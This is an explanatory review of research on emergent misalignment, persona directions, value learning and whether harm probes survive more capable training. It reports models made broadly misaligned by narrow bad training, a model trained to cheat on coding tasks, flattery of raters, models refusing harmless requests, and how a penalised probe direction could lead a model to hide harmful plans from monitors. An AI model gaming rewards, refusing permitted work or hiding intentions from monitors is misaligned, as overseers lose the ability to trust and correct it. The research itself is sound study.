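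We would expect a switch to reverse quickly, but differences in the training data can also cause a quick reversal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost immediate recovery, but attributes most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. Once the lengths matched, further training could again move the models back and forth between misalignment and alignment. OpenAI's experiment would need a similar check to rule out this kind of cause.

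### Persona vectors and the case for one direction

Researchers can also find a persona direction without an SAE. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a method that needs only a plain-language description of a trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The method produces a persona vector, which is the difference between the mean activations of two groups. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for evil, one group comes from system prompts that tell the model to be evil and the other from prompts that tell it to be kind. Researchers can use the vector to steer or monitor a model.

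Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a difference of means to find directions in models that bad training had already misaligned. Li and colleagues report that the directions from different training sets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues concluded that different kinds of bad training converge on one representation of misalignment.

### Similar directions from similar datasets

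Later work found that the convergence depends on which datasets researchers compare. Li and colleagues computed misalignment directions in two 32-billion-parameter models and averaged the cosine similarities over all layers.

| Training sets compared | Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen2.5 | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo 3.1 | 0.77 |
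| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen2.5 | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 | −0.04 |

The third comparison changes only the format, and the similarity drops well below 0.8. So the directions are similar partly because the training examples share a format.

An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. The comparison does not include a random direction, so the increase may not be specific to the insecure-code direction. Even so, one model's misalignment direction can't be relied on to reduce misalignment in another.

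Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from code, medical, financial and sports advice in Qwen2.5 after whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. For example, the directions (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but only because both have a large first entry. If activations vary ten times as much in that entry as in the other two, whitening turns the directions into (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the similarity falls to 0.5. In the real data, whitening reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

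After whitening, the code and medical directions had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Code directions from separately trained models had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise doesn't explain the low figures. The code and medical advice datasets therefore share a substantial component, while the other pairs share only weak ones.

Both studies find that the directions don't all lie along a single axis, but they differ on which datasets are most alike. Medical advice and insecure code are the closest pair in Drake and Eberstadt's Qwen models and the furthest apart in Li and colleagues' Olmo model. The studies used different models and measures, so the exact pattern of overlaps isn't yet reliable.

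### A subspace that exists before the bad training

Nadaf found more overlap by starting from a model that had not been trained to misbehave. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf used such differences to build a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four fields. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between pairs of these subspaces was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

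This overlap is less remarkable given that subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped even more across fields, at 0.80. A prompt that asks for formal language has much the same effect in medicine as in coding, and the same may be true of a prompt that describes a reckless speaker.

The causal evidence is stronger. Adding the persona subspace to the model's activations before narrow training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. So this model already had the means to produce broad misbehaviour before that training.

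### Most of the changed features have nothing to do with alignment

A third group, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, repeated the SAE comparison on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They trained one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field, so that comparing the two cancels changes due to the field itself. They classified the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most had no apparent connection to alignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation or particular tokens.

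Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models. Features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant fell. The researchers selected about 30 plausible features per model and steered along each one, and 20% of them caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the bad training itself. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment.

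The size of a feature's change did not predict how well it worked for steering, so a researcher who looked only at the largest changes would mostly find by-products of training. Because the features were selected by meaning, the 20% covers only features that already looked suspicious and is not an estimate of how many other features might matter.

The researchers also traced the effective features to web documents containing stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Training on stories about villains apparently affects the assistant's character less than training on examples in which the assistant answers like a villain.

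### Why a general solution may be easier to learn

Bad medical advice could teach a model to give bad medical advice and nothing else. To see why it might not, let v be a direction for a malicious or careless character that the model already has. Training could produce bad advice in either of two ways:

general: h′ = h + αv

narrow: h′ = h + α m(h) v

Here m(h) is 1 on medical questions and 0 on all others. The two rules have the same effect on a training set that contains only medical questions, so the data give no reason to prefer the narrow one. The general rule is also simpler, because training only has to increase α. The narrow rule also needs a gate. The model can already recognise medical questions, but training must connect that recognition to v.

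Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism of this kind, in which bad examples amplify an existing persona because doing so makes those examples more probable. To test whether the persona is a shortcut, Drake and Eberstadt limited how much training could change a model. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be, and they trained the model at four ranks.

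| LoRA rank | Broadly misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Training all the weights produced almost no broad misbehaviour (0.3%). At rank 1, broad misbehaviour was even more common than the behaviour in the training set. These results are consistent with a model adopting the bad character when training can change little of it, and learning the specific task when training can change more.

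Other results limit the explanation. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did not show this pattern and stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Training on bad medical advice made 22% of answers misaligned even when it could change every weight. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early usually avoided emergent misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the narrow task. In those cases the models learned most of the narrow task first, but we would expect the reverse if the general solution were always easier. With medical data, though, broad misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from the task.

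### Blocking the general solution

If training relies on an existing persona, removing that persona during training should prevent broad misalignment. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations at every step, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But with the persona removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour. The model may need the persona to give bad advice at all, in which case the experiment didn't distinguish a general solution from a narrow one.

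Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite result when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. They suggest that the training compensated for the steering. Suppose giving bad advice requires a component of 5 along the persona direction. If steering subtracts 4 throughout training, the weights must supply 9, and all 9 remain when the steering stops. If steering adds 4 instead, the weights need to supply only 1. Chen and colleagues proposed a preventive method based on this idea.

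The difference between the two interventions may explain the conflicting results. When a fixed amount is subtracted, training can compensate by increasing the component along the direction. Projection removes that component however large it becomes, so increasing it has no benefit at that layer.

### Whether good behaviour spreads as widely

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training for good behaviour also has broad effects. They wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk. They then replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on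 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

The closest parallel to emergent misalignment is a model whose 5% came entirely from health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a test of general misalignment improved by only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance.

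The improvement depended more on the reward than on the conversations. When the researchers used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the beneficial traits. Refusals on the alignment tests also rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, but this explains at most part of the gain, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when only cases where neither model refused were counted.

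The good behaviour also seemed to last. After further training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for another model. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the first model's greater resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general.

Good behaviour can therefore spread from one field to many others, but the results don't show that it spreads as easily as bad behaviour. The amount and type of training differed, and the baseline model already behaved well on many tests, which left little room for improvement.

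Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that alignment may be relatively low-dimensional, meaning that a few broad traits govern many kinds of good behaviour. Their survey of OpenAI models gives this modest support. The first principal component of the models' scores on many alignment tests explained 28% of the variance, compared with 15 to 21% for shuffled scores. The scores share a common factor, but most of their variation lies outside it. A common factor in test scores across models also need not correspond to a single direction in any model's activations.

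### A change of character or a change of morality

The features that control emergent misalignment mostly look like parts of a character. They respond to villains, sarcastic advisers and jailbreak personas, and the training that causes the misalignment also weakens the features for the assistant's usual identity. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses character to explain why the changes in behaviour are coherent rather than scattered errors.

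The result for unpopular tastes is particularly hard to explain with a moral direction. In that training set, the assistant says it enjoys things like out-of-tune recorder solos, which harms nobody. But training Qwen2.5 on it produced a direction about as close to the one from bad medical advice as any pair that Li and colleagues compared. A contrary or perverse character could explain this similarity. So could the general goodness scale that Liga and colleagues found, since it covers taste as well as morality.

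Li and colleagues reject the idea of a complete switch to an evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt was from the bad training data in the original model's activations, and found that the retrained models misbehaved less on more distant prompts. The average correlation was −0.73, though they computed it on groups of up to 20 prompts, which averages out much of the variation between individual prompts. When a system prompt told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08. But that average includes −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma, and in Olmo the system prompt produced almost the same pattern as bad training. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a switch that affects all prompts equally than against a persona having any role.

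The results fit a simple change in the model's character better than they fit a compact representation of morality. The direction can be simple because, like a reward head, it relies on what the rest of the network has already learned. A model that consistently recommends crimes must have some knowledge of which acts are crimes, but the direction doesn't show how compactly the model stores that knowledge. A change of character can also explain why good behaviour spreads, since a more honest and careful assistant would do better on tests of both medical advice and coding.

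Researchers could test this more directly by training moral probes on a model before the narrow training and running them on the same descriptions of other people's conduct afterwards. If the probes still separated right from wrong while the model recommended crimes, the training would have changed the model's character without much altering its representation of morality. If the probes failed, researchers would need to train new ones to find out whether the moral information had disappeared or only moved to other directions.

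## What a simple representation implies about learning values

Emergent misalignment suggests that a model's character can change along very few directions. In a comment on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, Beren Millidge takes this as evidence that a model's understanding of morality also occupies a very small subspace. If so, values might be easy to learn, but a small subspace in a trained model doesn't show how much the model had to learn first, or whether training will pick out the intended value.

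### Millidge's argument

Millidge's 2024 essay answers a common worry, that an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment. On that view, a system that starts out well behaved will pursue a flawed stand-in for its goal as it improves. He expects the opposite, for five reasons:

1. *Reward models are small.* A small reward head makes a usable judge of answers, although developers give it little attention.
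2. *Doubt is easy to handle.* A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume that it is bad. An agent that is unsure how to reach a goal has to explore.
3. *Judging is easier than acting.* Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, and we can often tell that a situation would be good without knowing how to bring it about.
4. *People show the same pattern.* Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and few from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Young children know what they want long before they can arrange it.
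5. *Values come almost free with a world model.* People discuss values constantly, so a network that learns to predict text learns them along the way.

The small size of a reward head is little evidence that judging is easy, because the network beneath it does most of the computation. A language model's choice of its next token is also a linear readout of its last activation, so the same reasoning would imply that acting is as easy as judging.

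Assuming the worst in doubtful cases works only if those cases can be identified. A linear probe's score, w · h + b, has no term for how unfamiliar the activation h is. Some harm probes labelled most harmful requests from new datasets as harmless.

Judging by a standard may well be easier than acting on it, but this is true even of bad standards. For example, checking whether an answer pleases a rater is easier than writing one that does. Judging also takes capability when the outcome is uncertain, since deciding whether a drug policy is good requires predicting its effects. An AI also differs from children in that it would have to learn other people's wants, whereas children know their own.

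The claim about world models is the strongest, because base models learn moral distinctions from text alone. But Millidge's earlier essay, *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which he describes as speculative, divides the learning of values into two parts. Unsupervised learning, mostly from language, supplies the concepts, and this is the only part that comes with the world model. Reinforcement learning and associations with basic reward signals then bind those concepts to behaviour.

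Millidge doesn't claim that alignment is solved, and he leaves open whose values an AI should have. He thinks it is trivial to give a goal to an agent that plans explicitly, but says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly from trained habit. He also warns that an agent that optimises directly against its reward model could find errors in it, particularly if the agent is much more capable than the reward model.

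That last reservation weakens the argument from easy judging, because a judge can generalise well to ordinary cases and still fail when an agent searches through many plans. Suppose the judge wrongly gives top marks to one bad plan in 10,000. An agent that proposes a single bad plan will almost never benefit from the mistake, but one that searches through 100,000 bad plans will almost certainly find one that gets top marks.

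### How many demonstrations it takes

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* tries to calculate how much a small number of dimensions helps. Its formula comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone pursuing it.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward in each state s is a weighted sum of k known features:

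R(s) = w · φ(s)

Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. In highway driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another, and another whether it is in the middle lane. Each future step counts γ times as much as the one before, so γ = 0.99 means looking roughly 100 steps ahead.

Let μ be the list of the features' expected totals, discounted in this way. The value of a way of behaving is then w · μ, so a learner that matches the expert's μ does as well as the expert whatever the weights are. The learner estimates μ by averaging over m demonstrations. To come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

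m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The factor k appears because Abbeel and Ng bound the error in value by the length of the error in μ, a vector with k entries. To keep that length below ε/2, they estimate each entry to within ε/(2√k). Making an average √k times as precise takes k times as many demonstrations.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, ten features require about 120 million demonstrations (20 million × ln 400), and a thousand features require about 21 billion (2 billion × ln 40,000). The post concludes that we are doomed if values have a thousand dimensions, but that ten might be manageable.

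The calculation is right, but it doesn't support that conclusion. The post describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. But ε is an amount of total reward, which can reach 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance means ε = 10, which divides both figures by 10,000.

The gap between ten and a thousand dimensions also mostly disappears under a better bound. Three years after the original paper, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved for a related algorithm that it is enough to have

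m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where ε′ is ε/3 if there are no other sources of error. Here k appears only inside the logarithm. Because the weights sum to 1, the error in value can't exceed the largest error in any one entry of μ, so the required precision doesn't depend on the number of entries. Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis of the number of demonstrations applies to the original algorithm too.

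| Bound (γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Original, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Later, ε = 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8 |

Both formulas give a sufficient number of demonstrations, but far fewer may be enough. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, and a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance. The original bound with ε = 0.1 gives about a billion for that case, although part of the difference is that "approaching" the expert is a looser standard than the bound's.

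A more basic problem is that the learner is given the features in advance. It already has a feature for collisions, for example, and only has to learn how much they matter. Abbeel and Ng list the automatic construction of features as an open problem. In a language model, pretraining constructs the features, and the bound doesn't count the text used for pretraining. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that, once a network computes the right features, their number has little effect on how many demonstrations are enough to weight them.

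The method also doesn't have to recover the expert's actual reward, because it guarantees only similar performance in the same environment. In one driving simulator demonstration, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The algorithm imitated this style using a reward with a large weight on the middle lane and a very small positive weight on collisions. The two minutes of driving were consistent with both indifference to collisions and a slight preference for them.

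*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* also proposes an experiment to predict answers to questions about values from a growing number of pairwise comparisons, and find the point where further comparisons stop helping much. According to the post, with about ten dimensions that point should come at around 150 comparisons. Such a result would show that a few numbers summarise the preferences in the sample, given features the predictor already has, but not how hard those features were to learn.

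### The elephant objection

Another commenter on the post objected to Millidge's inference from directions to simple values. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but no one could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The direction works because the rest of the network already represents what elephants are, and a goodness direction likewise relies on the model's existing understanding of goodness. We therefore can't infer from the number of directions how much data a mind needs to learn either concept.

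Millidge accepts that the direction doesn't describe goodness by itself. In his reply, he locates the concept in the weights that the direction acts on, which link goodness to the other things the model has learned. He argues that these weights can't take up too much space, because a model with 8 billion parameters has a decent approximation of goodness and, at one byte per weight, fits it into 8 gigabytes along with everything else it has learned. He would like someone to measure what fraction of a model's weights deals with a given concept. He also guesses that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation in how good people consider different actions.

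The size of an eight-gigabyte model limits how complex its representation of values can be, but the limit is very loose. Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, about a million times what it takes to store a single direction. The same limit applies to every other concept in the model, such as elephants or tax law, so it gives no reason to think that values are simpler. It also applies only to the model's approximation of values, which may be poor.

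The post also argues that human values are probably simple because evolution could shape motivation only through a few narrow channels in the brain. One comment replies that a short reward function doesn't limit the complexity of the values a mind learns from it. What a mind learns also depends on its experience, which takes an enormous number of bits to describe. The same is true of an AI trained on a large body of text with a simple loss function.

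### Four separate claims

"Models learn human values easily" can mean any of four things:

- *Presence*: the model's activations contain the concept.
- *Few labels*: a small number of labelled examples can pick the concept out.
- *Selection*: training settles on the intended concept instead of another that fits the same data.
- *Motivation*: the concept guides what the model does.

The presence of information about morality and harm in language models has the most evidence, at least for clear cases. Probes detect moral content that word counts miss, and chat models usually answer correctly when asked directly whether a request is safe.

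Luo and colleagues needed only five examples of each quality of an answer, which is good evidence that a few labels can be enough. But the examples have to vary in the right ways, or a probe may learn to tell questions from commands instead of learning the intended quality.

### Selecting a value over its near neighbours

Two concepts can give the same answers on the training data but different answers elsewhere. "Pleases the rater" and "helps the user" may be such a pair. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can do equally well on a training set while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing isn't enough to assure us that widely deployed, generally intelligent systems are safe.

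A simple representation of the intended value doesn't determine whether training will select that value or a close alternative. If training favours simple solutions, it will select the intended value only if that value is simpler than the alternatives, and many of those are simple too. For example, whether a text is formal is also easy to read from a single direction.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model predicts a user's choices from values or from superficial traits of this kind. It shows the model a series of choices the user made between two AI systems. For example, the user might always choose a system that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The test question then swaps the styles, so the system that avoids harm writes informally and the fair one writes formally. The model has to predict which one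 the user would choose.

Nine models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3, followed the deeper value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials. Every model was below 50%, and larger models followed it slightly less often than smaller ones. Explicitly instructing the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The number of examples made almost no difference. The rate was about 30% whether the prompt contained the smallest number of examples or 40. Bayes' rule gives a likely reason, because the value and the style predict every example equally well:

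odds of value over style afterwards = odds beforehand × 1

If so, the benchmark measures the assumptions that a model starts with. Suppose the model starts with odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, that the value drives the user's choice. It then sees one case in which the user gives up the formal style to keep the value, and this case is nine times as likely if the value drives the choice. The odds rise to 3.9, or a probability of about 79%. This one example would therefore shift the odds more than any number of examples in which the value and the formal style coincide.

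The examples support both interpretations equally, so a rate below 50% is not exactly a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and describe the perfect overlap as a worst case. In their checks with human participants, they told people which values to look for, so the checks don't show what people would have guessed in the models' place. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they learned the preferences from a prompt, not through training.

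When the researchers also named the values at stake, the models matched them to the options with high accuracy. The models could recognise the values, but usually didn't infer that a value explained the user's choices.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested selection by training models. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They midtrained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that behave well when they have a chance to misbehave, and a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. A third copy had no midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

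| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like the documents | Good documents did best and bad documents worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from a safety textbook | Same order, with smaller differences |
| Realistic chats | Good and bad documents mostly gave similar scores, at or above those of the third copy |
| Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

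The first copy may have learned how AIs choose in this kind of story, which is close to, but not the same as, learning to choose well. In chats, the bad documents helped about as much as the good ones, so the topic may have mattered more than how the AIs in the stories behaved. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned the wrong lesson or learned the right one and then lost it in later training. OpenAI calls the results preliminary. It tested only one type of document and says 340 million tokens may have been too few.

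In this experiment, training a model on text about good conduct was not enough to make it behave well across different situations. The form of the training probably matters, since Jagadeesh and colleagues saw broader effects when they rewarded good conduct directly.

### Knowing and caring

A model that has learned the right concept may still act on something else. Refusal in OLMo-3 depended little on the model's broader moral judgment, and models did not work harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

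Some sceptics expect this gap to persist, because the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about psychology will probably also reason badly about biochemistry, so pressure to be accurate in one field helps in the other. But an AI that cares less about human welfare can predict the economy just as well. On this view, the complexity of human values makes the problem worse, because a good reasoner can work out complicated facts for itself, but reasoning well doesn't lead it to adopt a complicated set of preferences.

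Their opponents reply that training corrects whatever the developer chooses to score. If half of the training examples test conduct, training penalizes a bad preference as much as a false belief. The corrections also become finer as training goes on. For instance, a model that has learned never to lie will lose points for refusing to lie when a lie would protect someone from being murdered.

The sceptics answer that the score depends only on behaviour. Suppose an AI wants to calculate digits of pi and believes it will be able to calculate more of them if it does what its developers want. It gets the same score as an AI that shares the developers' goals, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. The problem can also arise without an AI that plans around its own training, because a model that simply flatters its raters can score highly too.

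Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, takes a position between the two in an essay he wrote shortly before he was due to join Anthropic. He agrees that an AI can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely that the concept will shape the AI's motives. Natural selection could not make people care about inclusive genetic fitness itself, because until recently people had no concept of it. Language models, however, learn what helpfulness and honesty are before developers train them to be helpful and honest.

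Work on emergent misalignment gives this some support, since narrow training seems to have strengthened a character the model had already learned. But models also learn about villains and flatterers from text, so learning human concepts early makes bad motives easier to acquire too.

Carlsmith also questions how accurate the values need to be. He accepts that an AI optimising the whole future for its own long-term goals could ruin it if those goals were slightly wrong. But an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize control can have stranger motives, provided they lead to safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets. He compares such an AI to an image classifier that is reliable enough to use even though certain altered pictures fool it. A rough concept of harm might therefore be good enough for this kind of AI, if the concept governs its actions. He still considers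 it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power.

### Whether simplicity favours values over capabilities

Simplicity would make alignment generalise further than capabilities only if values were simpler than capabilities in a way that affects learning. Finding linear directions for values doesn't show this, because linear probes can also recover syntax, tense and a node's depth in a tree.

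Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, cite growing evidence that a reinforcement learning agent's estimates of future reward and its policy for choosing actions may also be low-dimensional. They use this evidence to justify passing the agent's features through a fixed projection onto a small subspace. If a compact representation is a sign that something is easy to learn, skilled action may be easy to learn too.

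*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (Bushnaq, 2026) argues that the preference for simple solutions helps capabilities more than alignment. The simplest program that predicts a lot of data about the world will contain a good description of the world. But the simplest program that scores well on human feedback need not have the values behind that feedback, because those values might not earn the highest score. For example, an AI with something like human empathy might stop to wonder whether solving ten million calculus problems is a good use of its time, and so solve fewer than an AI that cared only about the problems.

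In that example the near neighbour scores higher than the intended value, so a simpler representation of the intended value wouldn't be enough to make the model learn it. The example is hypothetical, though, and Bushnaq doesn't estimate how often good values would lower a model's score. Developers can also change the scoring when they notice such a case.

He also points to a difference in what happens after a model learns something wrong. Suppose a model has learned from flawed data that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. When it uses logarithms to model a suspension bridge, the results will be inconsistent, and it can trace the error and ignore the habit. Suppose instead that it has learned a mixture of kindness and a wish to make people dependent on it. The wish doesn't make any calculation fail, and the model will judge it by the desires it already has. The model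 could compare the wish with its concept of human values, which Millidge has good reason to think it has, but it would correct the wish only if it already wanted to live up to those values.

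## Whether simple value representations will last in more capable systems

Even if a current model has a usable concept of harm, a stronger successor may not keep it. The successor might store the same information along a different direction, in which case a developer could refit the probe. It might also keep the direction but stop using it in decisions, or replace our concept of harm with others that agree with it only on familiar cases. A probe could still score well without detecting either of the last two changes.

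### Why moral content might persist

What people write depends heavily on what they approve of, so representing moral distinctions helps a model predict text. These distinctions remain useful after pretraining, because an assistant still has to predict which answers people will accept. In OLMo-3, the moral subspace barely moved during reinforcement learning, and Reblitz-Richardson could read moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 checkpoints, although accuracy can stay at 100% while the representation gradually degrades.

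Post-training may even make a model use such content more. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to find words that an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation changes the last layer's activations at that token and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J. Leaving out a normalisation step, the score for every word in the vocabulary is

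scores = W J h

where W contains the model's output vectors. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens.

They applied it to a message from a user whose pain had gone after taking Tylenol. Before a post-trained Claude model had read the user's question, its top words included "unsafe" and "dangerous" when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, and "safe" when the dose was normal. The base model's top words at the same point were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. In general, the base models wrote similar answers but represented such reactions mainly once they began to reply. Post-training seems to have made an existing concept active earlier.

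However, the argument from usefulness only explains why a system would represent people's values, not why it would be motivated to act on them. A con artist, for example, needs to know what people consider wrong but does not use that knowledge to avoid doing it.

### Reinforcement learning beyond human text

Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or long computer tasks rewards results. If a moral distinction never affects the score, training does nothing to preserve it, and updates made for other purposes could slowly erode it. If ignoring the distinction raises the score, training will weaken its influence.

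Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Its training began with synthetic documents about cheating, followed by reinforcement learning on coding and then safety training. On 40 ordinary coding requests, Gurnee's team counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" ranked among the lens's top ten at the start of the reply. In a model without this training, they almost never did. The count rose after the document stage and again after the coding stage, then fell only partly after safety training. The model's misbehaviour on longer coding tasks also persisted after safety training.

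Reinforcement learning changed which concepts were active, but the active concepts were still recognisable. This is weak evidence that simple value representations last, because the lens can return only words in the vocabulary and would not have revealed an unfamiliar concept. The model had also learned about cheating from text. Neither this experiment nor the one on OLMo-3 followed moral probes through the long reinforcement learning of a frontier model, where any erosion should be greatest.

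### Training pressure on a monitored direction

Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a harm probe responds:

loss = task loss + β(h · v)

The model can lower the penalty by no longer planning anything harmful, or by moving the same information to a perpendicular direction u. An activation of 3v incurs a penalty of 3β, while 3u incurs none, and later layers only need to learn to read u instead of v. If the harmful plan earns more reward on the task, training favours keeping the plan and hiding it along u.

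The best evidence that a model can keep a behaviour while its simple representation weakens is Brugere and colleagues' defence against abliteration, in which models still refused after the refusal direction had become much less informative. They designed the training to have this effect, however, and a developer who only monitors a model with a probe puts much less pressure on the representation. Discarding training runs that the probe flags still applies some pressure, because it selects for models that the probe doesn't flag.

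Training what a model says can also change its activations. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in conversations without an interruption, and the lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honest" in its activations during those conversations. Ablating the directions for those words largely reversed the improvement. This is a promising way to strengthen a value, but punishing a model for admitting bad intentions might similarly remove the words from its activations while leaving the intentions in place. A separate experiment is needed to test this.

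### Reasoning over many steps

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it acts, but a probe usually reads one activation or an average of several. If each of 1,000 steps lowered the harm signal by 0.01, the signal would fall by 10 in total, but the change at any single step would be hard to distinguish from noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Reblitz-Richardson could make GPT-OSS 20B comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones by starting its reasoning with an argument, which shows how much the intervening reasoning can matter. The model complied with 6 of 10 harmful requests in the first test and 5 of 10 when he repeated it. It refused all 7 harmless requests. Because the samples are so small, the true compliance rate in the first test could be anywhere from about 31 to 83%, and the true refusal rate for harmless requests could be anywhere from 65 to 100%.

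The decision to refuse seems to come earlier in Llama-3.1 8B than in GPT-OSS. At the layer where Reblitz-Richardson read Llama's refusal direction, swapping in harmful content moved the activation towards refusal, but swapping it out had no consistent effect. He infers that the decision to refuse had already been made by that point. GPT-OSS's decision can still change while it reasons, which lets it correct a mistake but also gives an attacker's arguments more time to change the outcome.

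These reversals are changes in behaviour, and Reblitz-Richardson wrote the decisive reasoning himself, so they don't show that the model's concept of harm changed. He also measured the model's activations, which moved towards compliance along the refusal direction as the excuses grew stronger. But they moved as far along about one in five random directions, so the movement wasn't specific to refusal. During the model's reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral content. The model's refusals therefore probably still depend on harm, though this evidence is only correlational.

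Some reasoning may never appear as text. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* that part of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, passes activations through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible. A probe could still read the activations on each pass, but a direction fitted on one pass might fail on the next.

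### The meaning of "harm" for an act no one has judged

Suppose a future system can painlessly merge two people's minds into one, at their request, an act no one has ever had to judge. A toy model can illustrate how a harm direction would classify it. The model's activations have two numbers, one for suffering and one for a person ceasing to exist. In the training examples, every harmful act is at (1, 1) and every harmless one is at (0, 0). The merger is at (0, 1), because nobody suffers but two people no longer exist separately.

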